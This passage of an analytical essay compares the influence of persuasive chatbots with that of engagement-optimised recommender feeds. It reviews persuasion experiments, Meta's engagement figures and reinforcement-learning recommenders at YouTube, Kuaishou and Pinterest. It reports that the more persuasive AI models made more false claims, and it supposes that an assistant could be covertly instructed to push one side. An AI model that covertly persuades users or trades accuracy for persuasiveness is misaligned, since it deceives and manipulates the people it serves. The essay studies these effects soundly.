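Researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether an AI can change a person's opinion when told to try. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked with a model arguing for one side, for an average of nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect in points by comparing these participants'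 later ratings with those of a control group.

A conversation with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, shifted people's opinions by about 10 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of that effect, or roughly 4 points, remained. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point on average. Filling the conversation with facts and figures worked best, but the more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

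Other experiments have found effects of a similar size, though they vary widely. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters discuss a real election with a model that favored one candidate. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. American opinions of Trump were presumably too settled to move much. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that three rounds of dialogue with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

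All of these participants had agreed to join a study and gave one topic their full attention, and the models had instructions to persuade them. Ordinary chats seldom meet either condition. A feed post can also persuade more per minute than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a message of about 200 words instead of talking with GPT-4o. The message takes about a minute to read and moved them by about 7 points. The conversation moved participants about 3 points more but took nine times as long. Much of the conversation's effect therefore seems to come from presenting a good argument that someone reads to the end, which a recommender can also do.

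### The break-even point

If people spend 16 times as many hours on feeds as on conversational AI, as in the middle case, an average hour of dialogue must influence them 16 times as much as an average hour of feed for the two to have the same total effect. Across the full range of cases, this multiple runs from 8 to 37.

Whether dialogue reaches 16 depends mostly on how much of it resembles the experiments. The following calculation uses the 4-point shift in opinion that remained a month after a nine-minute conversation. For the feed, it uses a hypothetical person who spends an hour a day on recommended items for a month, which moves their opinion on the same issue by 4 points. The feed figure is invented and probably too high, since field experiments on feeds have mostly found small effects on attitudes.

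It takes 30 hours of feed use to move opinion as much as 0.15 hours of persuasive conversation, so an hour of such conversation has 30 / 0.15 = 200 times the effect. Assistants would move opinion as much as feeds if 16 / 200 = 8% of their hours went to such conversations. For an average ChatGPT user, 8% is 17 minutes a month, or about two conversations like those in the experiment. If a month of feed use moves opinion by only 1 point, the necessary share falls to 2%.

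Because these shares are so small, comparing hours of use can't show which kind of AI has more influence over beliefs. A company or government that quietly instructed a popular assistant to argue for one side could soon reach 2%. OpenAI's data has no category for attempts to persuade, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how close ordinary use comes to that share. Practical guidance makes up well over 8% of requests, but advice on fitness or plumbing doesn't push a million people toward the same view.

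The calculation may also overstate the effect of dialogue. It assumes a second conversation on an issue is as effective as the first, but people who can be persuaded may already have changed their views. It considers one issue at a time, whereas a month of feed content covers hundreds of subjects, and small effects on each could add up to more than one large effect. It also doesn't account for people closing a chat that lectures them, and many would stop using an assistant that did it often.

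### Where the two kinds of system overlap

The comparison assumes that feeds and assistants are separate, which is becoming less true. Meta now runs every public Reels and feed post on Instagram through a language model, which records each post's topic, tone and other qualities for the recommender to use. Instagram users can write instructions in plain English to adjust what they see. Meta is also developing recommenders built around language models from the start. An hour with such a feed would still count as feed time in the table, although a model much like the one behind a chatbot would be choosing the posts.

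Assistants increasingly select things for people. When ChatGPT answers a request for a hotel in Lisbon with three options, it acts as a recommender. Fry told reporters that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only questions for which it searches the web. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge, notes that Fry did not say where the figure for Google came from.

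ChatGPT also carries advertising. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's ads, which had shown only a company's name, logo and link, would begin to include pictures of sponsored products. Fry said that ads had not reduced use of the product. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports Sensor Tower data showing that ChatGPT's share of US digital ad spending rose from under 0.2% to nearly 0.5% in the third quarter, compared with 22% for Facebook and 21% for Instagram. The travel companies Expedia and Booking Holdings, two of ChatGPT's three largest advertisers, used the ads to reach people planning trips.

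By this measure the two Meta apps are still 86 times as large as ChatGPT, a wider gap than the one in hours. OpenAI also has more than 100 million paying users, so it depends on ads far less than Meta does. A subscriber may be satisfied with a good answer that takes one minute, while an advertiser would rather they stayed for ten. If ads become a large part of OpenAI's income, the company will have the same reason as Meta to reward time and return visits, and it would then be competing for the attention of people who ask ChatGPT for advice.

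## What companies say better models do to engagement

The third premise in the argument for concern is that recommenders get better at raising engagement as companies give them more data and compute. Most of the public evidence comes from Meta, whose executives tell investors every quarter how much more people are using its apps and usually credit better recommendations for much of the increase. Some of their figures are growth from all causes since the same quarter a year earlier. Others are the effects of particular upgrades, which Meta presumably measures with A/B tests.

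### What Meta has credited to its recommenders

The table below draws on four Meta calls with investors. In July 2025, Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with raising time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. The next figures come from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), and the second-quarter 2026 figures come from its July 2026 call. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, from the call of October 21, 2026. The last three rows rely on an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the same call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

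| Quarter | Measure | Rise | Compared with | What Meta credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Time on Facebook | 5% | No upgrade | Recommendations |
| Q2 2025 | Time on Instagram | 6% | No upgrade | Recommendations |
| Q3 2025 | Time on Facebook | 5% | No upgrade | Recommendations |
| Q3 2025 | Time on Threads | 10% | No upgrade | That quarter's ranking changes |
| Q2 2026 | Time on Instagram | Double digits | A year earlier | "Largely" recommendations |
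| Q2 2026 | Video time on Facebook | 9% | A year earlier | Ranking, in the US and Canada |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram sessions | 15 basis points | No upgrade | One Reels ranking release |
| Q3 2026 | Time on Instagram Reels | Over 4% | No upgrade | That quarter's relevance changes |
| Q3 2026 | Time on Facebook Reels | 1% | No upgrade | A new retrieval system |
| Q3 2026 | Time per Instagram user | Double digits | A year earlier | More relevant, personal and recent posts |
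| Q3 2026 | Time per Threads user | Over 20% | A year earlier | More relevant, personal and recent posts |

Meta does not always make clear which comparison it is using. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that recommendations had "led to" 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, Meta's rival to X. Those figures could reflect either comparison. Li clarified the Threads figure by attributing the 10% to ranking changes made in that quarter alone. The table is based on the assumption that Facebook's 5% is the same kind of number. Threads was two years old then, so its recommender probably had more room to improve than Facebook's.

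The figures can't be compared over time because they measure different things. For Instagram, Meta gave the effect on time spent across the whole app in mid-2025, on sessions in July 2026, and on Reels, its short videos, in October 2026. A fall from 6% to 4% therefore doesn't show that upgrades are losing their effect. Executives who can choose among several apps and measures each quarter will also tend to mention the ones that did best.

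Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gave a more precise account in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). It replaced the usual stages of retrieval and ranking with a single model that did about ten times as much computation. Time spent rose by 0.54% in its main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. The new model also used reinforcement learning, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the extra computation. The complete rebuild raised time spent by about 1%, the same as Meta's new retrieval system on Facebook and much less than the 4% to 10% that Meta attributes to a whole quarter of changes.

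### What the compute buys

The release that Meta called its largest improvement to Reels ranking combined faster computation with a model that uses a longer history of each person's activity. Longer histories require much more computation in a standard transformer because it compares every item with every other, so doubling the history from 1,000 videos to 2,000 raises the number of comparisons from one million to four million. Meta is also recording more detail about each past interaction so that the model can learn which ones a person valued.

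More compute also lets a model score posts together. Instagram's model used to evaluate each Reel separately, but the version Li described in October ranks sequences of them. Someone who likes cooking may enjoy one pasta video and skip the fourth in a row, which a model that scores one video at a time can't predict. X handles a similar problem by applying a fixed penalty to repeated posts from the same author. Ranking sequences is more flexible but takes much more computation. Ten videos need ten scores, but there are 30,240 ways to choose and order five of them. No system could check every ordering of a large pool for each request, so it has to check only some of them.

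Language models help most with new posts, which have no record of responses to learn from. A language model can work out what a video is about as soon as someone uploads it. In October Li reported that almost 45% of the Reels that Instagram recommends were less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points in one quarter. The language model reads each post only once, and the recommender can reuse the result for every viewer, which limits the computation needed.

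Li explained Meta's longer-term plan in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026). Meta's current systems identify a post by a content ID, which works like a serial number and carries little information. Meta is developing IDs that describe the content, so that a model can infer why a post interests someone. It hopes to eventually replace its multi-stage recommender with a single model that produces recommendations much as a chatbot produces words.

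Companies can also use compute to automate some of the engineering. AI agents at Meta evaluate the quality of posts, look for trends and test ranking changes, and they were responsible for more launches in the first half of 2026 than before. According to 东方财富网's translation, Zuckerberg said in October that Meta was testing whether its new language model, Muse Wonder, could improve the recommendation and advertising systems by itself. If agents build more versions of a feed, companies have more to select from in A/B tests.

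### "Healthy scaling laws"

Meta's most direct claim about compute came in July 2026. It said that it had continuously pretrained a large model on recommendation data and had observed "healthy scaling laws" in the process. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into training a model and the size of the model's errors. It often takes the form of a power law:

error = *a* × compute^(−*b*)

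If *b* were 0.05, a number chosen only for illustration, ten times as much compute would cut the error by 11%, and another 11% cut would need another tenfold increase. So "healthy" scaling can mean that progress is predictable but each step needs far more compute than the one before.

Meta did not say which error it had measured, how fast the error fell, or over what range of compute. It most likely measured the error in predicting what people do next, since this kind of training usually reduces that error. Better predictions don't always raise engagement. Suppose a model estimates that someone has a 6% chance of finishing one video and a 3% chance of finishing another, and a larger model corrects these to 5% and 2%. The predictions have improved, but the videos stay in the same order, so the person sees the same feed.

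*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta, describes an earlier system in more detail. The recommender's quality followed a power law over a thousandfold range of training compute, and a version with 1.5 trillion parameters improved an engagement metric by 12.4% in live A/B tests. Neither result shows how engagement changes with compute alone, because the power law describes how well the model predicts, and the live test compared two systems that differed in design as well as size.

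Meta's demand for compute is indirect evidence. Li said in July that the core business still had "numerous ROI positive places" for more compute, meaning uses that would return more than they cost. In October Zuckerberg said Meta had not yet found the limit of what compute could do for that business. According to the summary in Statementdog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, the company had already expected to be short of compute for most of 2026. Meta can see its own test results, so it probably has good reason to think more compute helps. But the gains need not be large. Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, so a 0.1% increase would bring in an extra $63 million a quarter.

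Meta's total spending is also a poor guide to how much compute its recommenders get. Zuckerberg told investors that a substantial amount goes to training AI models that can compete with those of the leading labs.

### From one release to a year's growth

The smallest number in the table, a rise of 15 basis points in Instagram sessions, deserves the most attention because Meta ties it to a single release. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) cited it while reporting a "sharp increase" in time spent on the app. Sessions are a count rather than a percentage, so the figure most likely means a relative increase of 0.15%. At that rate, someone who used to open Instagram ten times a day would open it one extra time every 67 days.

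Small gains compound, so it is worth asking how many of them would add up to a 10% rise:

1.0015^*n* = 1.10

*n* = ln 1.10 / ln 1.0015 ≈ 63.6

Meta would need 64 such releases. To do that in a year, it would have to release more than one a week, each as good as the largest Reels ranking improvement it had ever launched.

This calculation does not refute Meta's statement that recommendations "largely" drove Instagram's growth, because that statement was about time. The two measures fit together as follows:

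total time = users × sessions per user × minutes per session

A better feed may keep people in the app longer without much changing how often they open it. Li said the gains from the July release were particularly strong in time spent and reshares, but she gave no figures for either.

October's figure for Reels suggests the effect on time can be much larger. If the 4% gain were repeated every quarter, time spent on Reels would grow 17% in a year. If Reels made up half of time spent on Instagram, each 4% gain would add about 2% to the whole app, or about 8% over four quarters. If half of the extra minutes on Reels replaced minutes in the main feed, the app's yearly gain would be about 4%. On these assumptions, upgrades could account for anything from less than half of a 10% rise to most of it, so Meta's "largely" is plausible, but its published figures don't establish it.

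Adding up the results of many A/B tests can also exaggerate their combined effect. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, and each result has a standard error of 0.05%. If the company launches every change that looks positive, it will launch about 50, with an average measured lift of 0.04%. It could then report a total gain of 2% when the real gain was zero. Launching only changes with a measured lift more than two standard errors above zero would shrink this false gain to about 0.3%. Meta has enough users to make its standard errors very small, so this exaggeration is probably a minor part of the 4%, but Meta did not say whether it had corrected for it.

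A better model may also raise engagement without total use of the app growing. An A/B test compares two groups over the same days, so it can find a gain even while both groups are using the app less. If people tire of an app and spend 2% less time on it each quarter, upgrades must add about 2% a quarter just to keep usage level.

### Other causes of growth

User growth explains little of the increase. Hutchinson reports that 3.64 billion people a day used at least one Meta app in the third quarter of 2026. Meta had reported more than 3.5 billion a year earlier, so the number grew by at most 4%. Instagram may have gained users faster than that, but its time per user also rose by a double-digit percentage.

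The effect of the spread of video is harder to separate from that of the recommender. Time spent watching video on Instagram rose more than 30% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Creators make more videos when the recommender favors them, which gives the recommender better videos to choose from, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Li also attributed that year's gains partly to "product work", meaning changes to the apps other than ranking. The men's soccer World Cup began in June 2026, which may have raised engagement in the second quarter.

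Notifications affect sessions most directly, because each one prompts a person to open the app. If Instagram sent more of them than a year earlier, year-on-year growth would include the effect. An A/B test of ranking would normally exclude it, since both groups receive notifications under the same rules.

Novelty effects can distort A/B tests. People may explore a feed more because it is different, then return to their old habits after a few weeks. An early result can even be the opposite of the long-term effect, as it was with Facebook's notifications. Meta reports figures for its upgrades without saying how long the tests ran.

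Executives also have a reason to credit AI with raising engagement. Meta's capital spending rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion a year later, and *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's AI commitments at $454.52 billion. Meta (2026) reported that revenue had risen 26% and costs 68%, with nearly half of the increase in costs coming from a $9.9 billion legal settlement. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg told investors that "our investments are paying off". Personal agents and smart glasses may take years to make a profit, so time on Instagram is one of the few returns Meta can point to now.

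Meta also has a reason to play the numbers down. The $9.9 billion settlement was with a group of state attorneys general, and TechSpot notes that other plaintiffs accuse the company of deliberately making its recommendations addictive. Exaggerating how well its software keeps people watching would not help Meta in court.

### Whose time it is

Time taken from rival apps is the cause that matters most for the argument about influence. An A/B test on Instagram counts a minute someone would have spent on TikTok the same as a minute they would have spent asleep, even though a recommender would have been choosing the videos on TikTok anyway.

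Worldwide figures suggest that much of the time platforms gain from better models is taken from other platforms or replaces time they would otherwise have lost. Sensor Tower estimated that time spent in social media apps grew 5% in 2025. Meta credited its upgrades with a 5% increase on Facebook in a single quarter of that year. If upgrades at every large platform had added 5% in new time each quarter, the worldwide total would have grown by about 22% over the year. Either the other platforms improved much less than Facebook, or most of the gains did not add to the total.

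The third premise therefore holds in a modest form. Upgrading a recommender raises engagement on the app that uses it, often by a few percent a quarter if Meta's figures are right. More compute probably contributes, though outsiders can't tell how much. But it doesn't follow that the total time people spend on apps with recommenders is growing nearly that fast.

Time spent is an incomplete measure of what better ranking does. A recommender that predicts people's responses more accurately may change which posts they see and how strongly they react, without increasing the time they spend on the platform.

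### What a long-run holdout group would show

Meta could settle many of these questions with a long-run holdout group. It would keep a random set of users on January's recommender while everyone else received each upgrade. Suppose that over the year time spent rose 12% for everyone else and 5% in the holdout group. The upgrades would then have raised time spent by 1.12 / 1.05 − 1 = 6.7%, and the holdout group's 5% would reflect video, the World Cup and everything else that affected both groups. After a year, most of the novelty would have worn off. Meta would also measure the upgrades' combined effect directly instead of adding up separate lifts.

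The holdout group could be small. If people average 50 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 40, about 58,000 people would be enough to detect a 1% change in time spent, using the three-standard-error rule. Detecting a 0.15% change would take about 2.6 million people, or one in 800 of Instagram's daily users. To isolate the effect of compute, Meta could give another group the new design trained with the old amount of compute.

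Engineers who kept the old recommender for comparison would have to decide whether to go on training it with new data. If they stopped, it would soon have no data on new creators and trends, and the upgrades would look better than they were. If they continued, it would learn partly from the clicks of people whose feeds the new version had chosen. Like any A/B test, the comparison would also miss effects that reach both groups, such as creators adapting their videos to the new recommender.

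A holdout group would not show where the extra minutes came from either. To find out, Meta could pay some people in both groups to share their phones' screen-time records. If those with the new recommender spent five more minutes on Instagram and five fewer on TikTok, the upgrade would have moved their attention from one recommender to another. If their total screen time rose by five minutes, the time would have come from something they did off their phones.

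## Training recommenders for long-term value

A better ranking model mostly predicts the next response more accurately. The fourth premise in the argument for concern is that companies increasingly train recommenders on what people do later, such as whether they return in the following weeks.

A recommender that maximizes immediate viewing can choose different posts from one that maximizes time over the whole session. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people on average watch a dance clip for two minutes and then spend five more in the app, but watch a cooking video for one minute and then stay for twelve. The first recommender would show the dance clip, while the second would show the cooking video because it leads to 13 minutes in total rather than 7.

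The time a user will spend later is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what the recommender shows next. Engineers who want to optimize it often use reinforcement learning.

### The terms and their counterparts in a feed

| Term | Meaning | In a feed |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the program knows when it chooses | The person's profile and history, the time of day |
| Action | What it can choose | A video, a screen of videos, or the weights in the value model |
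| Reward | The number that follows the choice | Minutes watched, a save, a quick return to the app |
| Policy | The rule that gives each action a probability in each state | The recommender |
| Discounted return | All rewards from now on, with later ones counting less | Viewing over the rest of a session, or over several visits |

The discounted return is

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next one, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate response counts, as in ordinary ranking. With γ = 0.75, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 6% of an immediate one. The weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ), a rough measure of how far ahead the program looks. That makes 4 steps for γ = 0.75, 10 for 0.9 and 20 for 0.95. Engineers also decide whether a step is a video, a screen or a visit, so the same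 γ can cover a few minutes or a few weeks.

### Learning from an older recommender's logs

Companies train recommenders mostly on logs of what earlier versions showed, because a half-trained recommender can't practice against itself as a chess program can and would have to practice on real people. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube did this with millions of videos to choose from. The system was one of several that picked candidates for YouTube's home page and side panel, which a separate ranking model then ordered. It used REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more probable in proportion to the return that followed it.

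Logs overrepresent whatever the old policy favored. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy picks the worst item most often and the best least often. Without a correction, the new policy learns to pick each item with probability proportional to its points multiplied by how often the old policy picked it. The best item then gets a probability of 4.5%, the same as the worst.

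The remedy is to multiply each logged example by an importance weight:

weight = π(video | state) ÷ β(video | state)

Here π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and β is the old policy's. If the old policy chooses a video one time in 1,000 and the new one chooses it one time in 100, each logged example of that choice counts ten times as much. With these weights, the simulated policy settles on the best item.

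An exact correction for a long session multiplies the ratios for all its steps. Ten ratios of 2 give a weight of 1,024, so a few unusual sessions could dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently chosen videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but their total watch time did not change significantly.

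### The top-K correction

YouTube shows a page of videos rather than one, which creates another problem. The ordinary correction keeps raising the best video's probability until that video has nearly all of it, even though a video needs only one place on the page. If the system draws K times, the chance that a given video appears is 1 − (1 − π)^K. The rate at which this chance rises with π is

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

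The top-K correction multiplies each training update by that amount. YouTube used K = 16:

| Probability π of choosing the video in one draw | Multiplier 16(1 − π)^15 | Chance that the video appears on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.8 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 97% |
| 0.50 | 0.0005 | 99.998% |

A rewarding video with a probability of 1% gets an update 13.8 times as large as usual. At 50%, the update is close to zero because the video is almost certain to be on the page already. Training therefore raises the probability of promising but rare videos quickly, then leaves the remaining probability for others. In a live test at YouTube, this increased watch time by 0.85%, a large gain there for a single change.

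YouTube added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours for both the test group and the control group, so the experiment measured only the effect of the correction, and the gain isn't evidence that looking further ahead helps. Even the 10-hour horizon ends before the next day.

### Whole screens and return visits

Another approach is to estimate the long-term value of each possible choice directly. The obstacle is the number of choices, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten videos from 1,000. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoid this with a method called SlateQ. It assumes that a person picks at most one video from a screen, or slate, and that only the picked video affects what follows. The value of a slate is then

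value of slate = Σ (probability of picking video *i* × long-term value of video *i*)

so the system has to learn a value for each video instead of each combination. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), an overview of the field, the discount factor in this setting reflects the expected length of a session. Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on YouTube's home page and report significantly more engagement than from recommendations based on immediate responses. The live version made a single round of improvement. It estimated what each video was worth if YouTube's existing recommender chose everything afterwards, and then picked better slates using those estimates.

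*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company, trained a policy to shorten the time between someone leaving the app and opening it again. The policy sets the value model's eight weights, each between 0 and 4, on predicted watch time, likes, follows, comments and other responses, but does not choose videos itself. It sets new weights each time a person's app requests six more videos, whereas people at X set such weights by hand for everyone.

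The time until a return is a difficult reward to learn from, and Cai and colleagues adjusted for three problems:

- Events outside the app affect when people return. The reward is therefore the actual time divided by a predicted time. If the model expected someone in ten hours and they came back in five, the ratio is 0.5.
- Heavy users return quickly whatever they see, so they would dominate the training. Kuaishou trains separate policies for heavy and light users.
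- The reward arrives hours or days late, by which time the policy has changed. Training gives less weight to examples that the current policy has moved away from.

The policy also receives an immediate reward for watch time and interactions. In a live test, people whose recommendations used the policy eventually opened the app 0.450% more often than people whose recommendations used a standard method of searching for good weights. Daily users rose 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and day-7 retention 0.063%. The gains took about 100 days to level off, so a two-week test would have missed most of them.

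### Kuaishou's user-author model

Kuaishou later applied reinforcement learning to the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates how many clicks, longer views, follows and paid gifts will result from showing a viewer more of a particular creator. The system then uses this estimate to raise or lower the score that the ordinary ranking model gave the creator's post.

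From July to October 2024, Kuaishou tested the model on live streams in its Kwai app, with more than 20 million people in the treatment group. Revenue rose 38.64%, but the number of people giving gifts each week rose only 5.37%, which suggests the average giver spent about a third more. The 95% confidence interval for the revenue increase was wide despite the test's size, from 13.43% to 60.31%, probably because a small number of viewers buy most of the gifts.

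The model had a much smaller effect on Kuaishou's main short-video feed, where the company used the model's estimates of future watch time. In a two-month test on 20% of users, watch time rose 0.131% and weekly retention rose 0.021%. Li, Gao and colleagues write that a retention gain of 0.02% reflects millions of additional active users, but on a platform with a billion users, that gain would be 200,000 users.

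### Pinterest's tests

Pinterest, where people save images and videos to personal boards, has tried both reinforcement learning and simpler methods. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on simulated users. The simulator is Pinterest's existing prediction model, which estimates whether someone would save a video, watch it, hide it or leave. The reward is the predicted probability of a save, and the discount factor is 0.75, so the policy looks about four videos ahead. Training took two days on eight GPUs.

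In a live test on 40 million users, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose 15.81%. But the baseline was easy to beat because it ranked videos only by the probability of an immediate save, whereas a normal value model combines many predictions. Total saves rose 3.69%, but saves per video watched fell about 5%. The policy seems to have increased saves partly by keeping people watching for longer.

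Pinterest's other recent systems use ordinary prediction and change what the model predicts. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also predicts whether someone will save a post (a "Pin") and then return to it. A return counts if the person taps the saved Pin within a week or just scrolls past it on the same day. In a two-month test with about 12 million people in each group, total time spent rose 0.39% and active users rose 0.10%.

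In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behavior that precedes more frequent use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two. Given one person who made this change and one who did not, a model using a single day of behavior could identify the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

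Clicking on many Pins was linked to lower later activity once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen, although it had seemed to be a good sign before the adjustment. Saving Pins and following a chain of related Pins remained good signs. Pinterest then rewarded Pins that drew people into a new interest or led to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session. It also penalized Pins that people opened and abandoned almost at once. Most of the resulting gains in engagement were between 0.1% and 0.5%.

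### Asking people whether they were satisfied

Kuaishou has also trained a recommender, called EASQ, on people's answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" People can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and users tap an answer less than 2% of the time, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the behavioral data would therefore far outweigh the answers. EASQ trains a small, separate set of parameters on the answers and prevents each kind of data from overwriting the parameters learned from the other. It then adjusts the main model toward ranking videos in the order the answers support, using a version of a technique for training chatbots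 on human preferences.

In a seven-day test of EASQ in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who leave a bad video immediately can't rate it. EASQ doesn't account for long-term effects either, because each answer concerns only the video on the screen.

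### Why return visits change so little

| System | What training rewards | How far ahead | Use of the app | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, return time | Quick returns, watch time, interactions | About 20 visits | Not reported | Day-7 retention +0.063% |
| Kuaishou, user-author (short video) | Future watch time | Later videos by the same author | Watch time +0.131% | Weekly retention +0.021% |
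| Pinterest, RecoMind | Predicted saves | About 4 videos | Long watches +15.81% | Not reported |
| Pinterest, revisitation | Saves that people return to | 7 days | Time spent +0.39% | Active users +0.10% |
| Pinterest, deeper sessions | Later saves, downloads, screenshots | Rest of the session | Time spent +0.10% | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Kuaishou, EASQ | "Satisfied" answers | Current video | Watch time +0.456% to +0.563% | 7-day retention measure +0.04% |

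A recommender has much more control over how long a session lasts than over whether the user returns. Each new video is another chance to keep someone scrolling, but whether they open the app tomorrow also depends on their job, habits, friends' messages and the other apps on their phone.

What most users see today also doesn't change whether they return. Suppose that 80% of users will come back tomorrow whatever they see today, 15% will not, and 5% could go either way. A better feed that persuades one in 100 of the undecided users to return raises retention by 0.05 percentage points, about the gain Kuaishou achieved in next-day retention. The same feed could add minutes to the sessions of everyone who was coming back anyway.

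Some of the contrast comes from the tests' different baselines. RecoMind achieved its large gains against a weak baseline, while Kuaishou compared its return-time policy with weights it had already tuned. Excluding RecoMind, the gains in ordinary use are all below 1%, though in most of these tests they are still several times larger than the gains in return visits.

### Where the method breaks down

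A retention gain of 0.05 percentage points is hard to detect. If 80% of people return, an A/B test needs about 11.5 million people in each group for that gain to equal three standard errors. Learning from the gain is harder than detecting it, because the algorithm must also identify which of the hundreds of videos someone saw made the difference.

Companies therefore reward behaviors that happen sooner and more often than retention, but a behavior can be correlated with retention without causing it. Wang and colleagues found that Pinterest users returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. People who like Pinterest more would stay longer and return sooner even if longer sessions had no effect. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about people who return quickly to saved Pins.

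Pinterest's penalty for abandoned Pins first applied to any Pin that someone closed within a second without doing anything else. Overall results for the home feed improved, and only because Pinterest kept measuring did it discover that retention was falling among less active users. These users make up their minds faster, so a quick look meant something different for them. Pinterest cut their threshold to half a second, and their retention trend turned positive.

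Missing data limits training over the longest horizons. To learn from a viewer's successive encounters with an author, Kuaishou has to find the previous encounter in its logs, and it succeeds only 47% of the time. A second model fills the gaps by predicting what the viewer's next encounter will look like, so the "lifelong" value in the paper's title depends heavily on predicted inputs.

Simulators are an unreliable substitute for real people. The user-author model raised watch time more than sixfold over an ordinary ranking model in simulated sessions, but by 0.131% on the live short-video feed. The live baseline was presumably much stronger, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. RecoMind's simulator underestimated the effect, predicting a 9.1% rise in long watches when the rise in the live test was 15.81%.

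### How far ahead deployed systems plan

Three of the six systems in the table use reinforcement learning. EASQ uses people's answers only to adjust the main model during training. Pinterest's other two systems predict a later event and add that prediction to the ranking, much as they would add the probability of a like. These systems can favor a Pin that people return to next week, but they do not plan a sequence of Pins to bring them back.

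*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that some deployed systems, including Kuaishou's OneRec, use reinforcement learning to make one model agree with another model's ranking, rather than to optimize long-term reward. A recommender described as using reinforcement learning may therefore not be trained for long-term value.

Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, developed a music recommender that comes closer to a real planner. It keeps the importance ratios for several steps, while YouTube kept only one. It can also simulate a listener's responses to different tracks, then choose the one with the highest predicted return over the session. So far they have reported results only on recorded data, partly evaluated using the same kind of simulated listener.

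Kuaishou's return-time policy has the longest horizon of the deployed systems. Its discount factor of 0.95 per visit gives an effective horizon of about 20 visits, which is four days for someone who opens the app five times a day. The longer horizon may also contribute less than the other parts of the method. In Kuaishou's simulator, users returned after 2.001 days on average under a basic version that counted only the next return. Including later returns reduced this by 2%, to 1.961 days. Adjustments for noise, bias and delay, together with immediate rewards, reduced it by another 3.5%.

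The A/B tests have the longest horizons. Pinterest judged its revisitation model over two months, and Kuaishou followed its return-time policy for more than 100 days. Because A/B testing selects for whatever it measures, tests this long can favor effects that last for months, possibly including changes in what people like. The fourth premise is therefore right about what companies aim for, but mostly wrong if it means that deployed recommenders plan many steps ahead.

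### Whether "user value" means more than continued use

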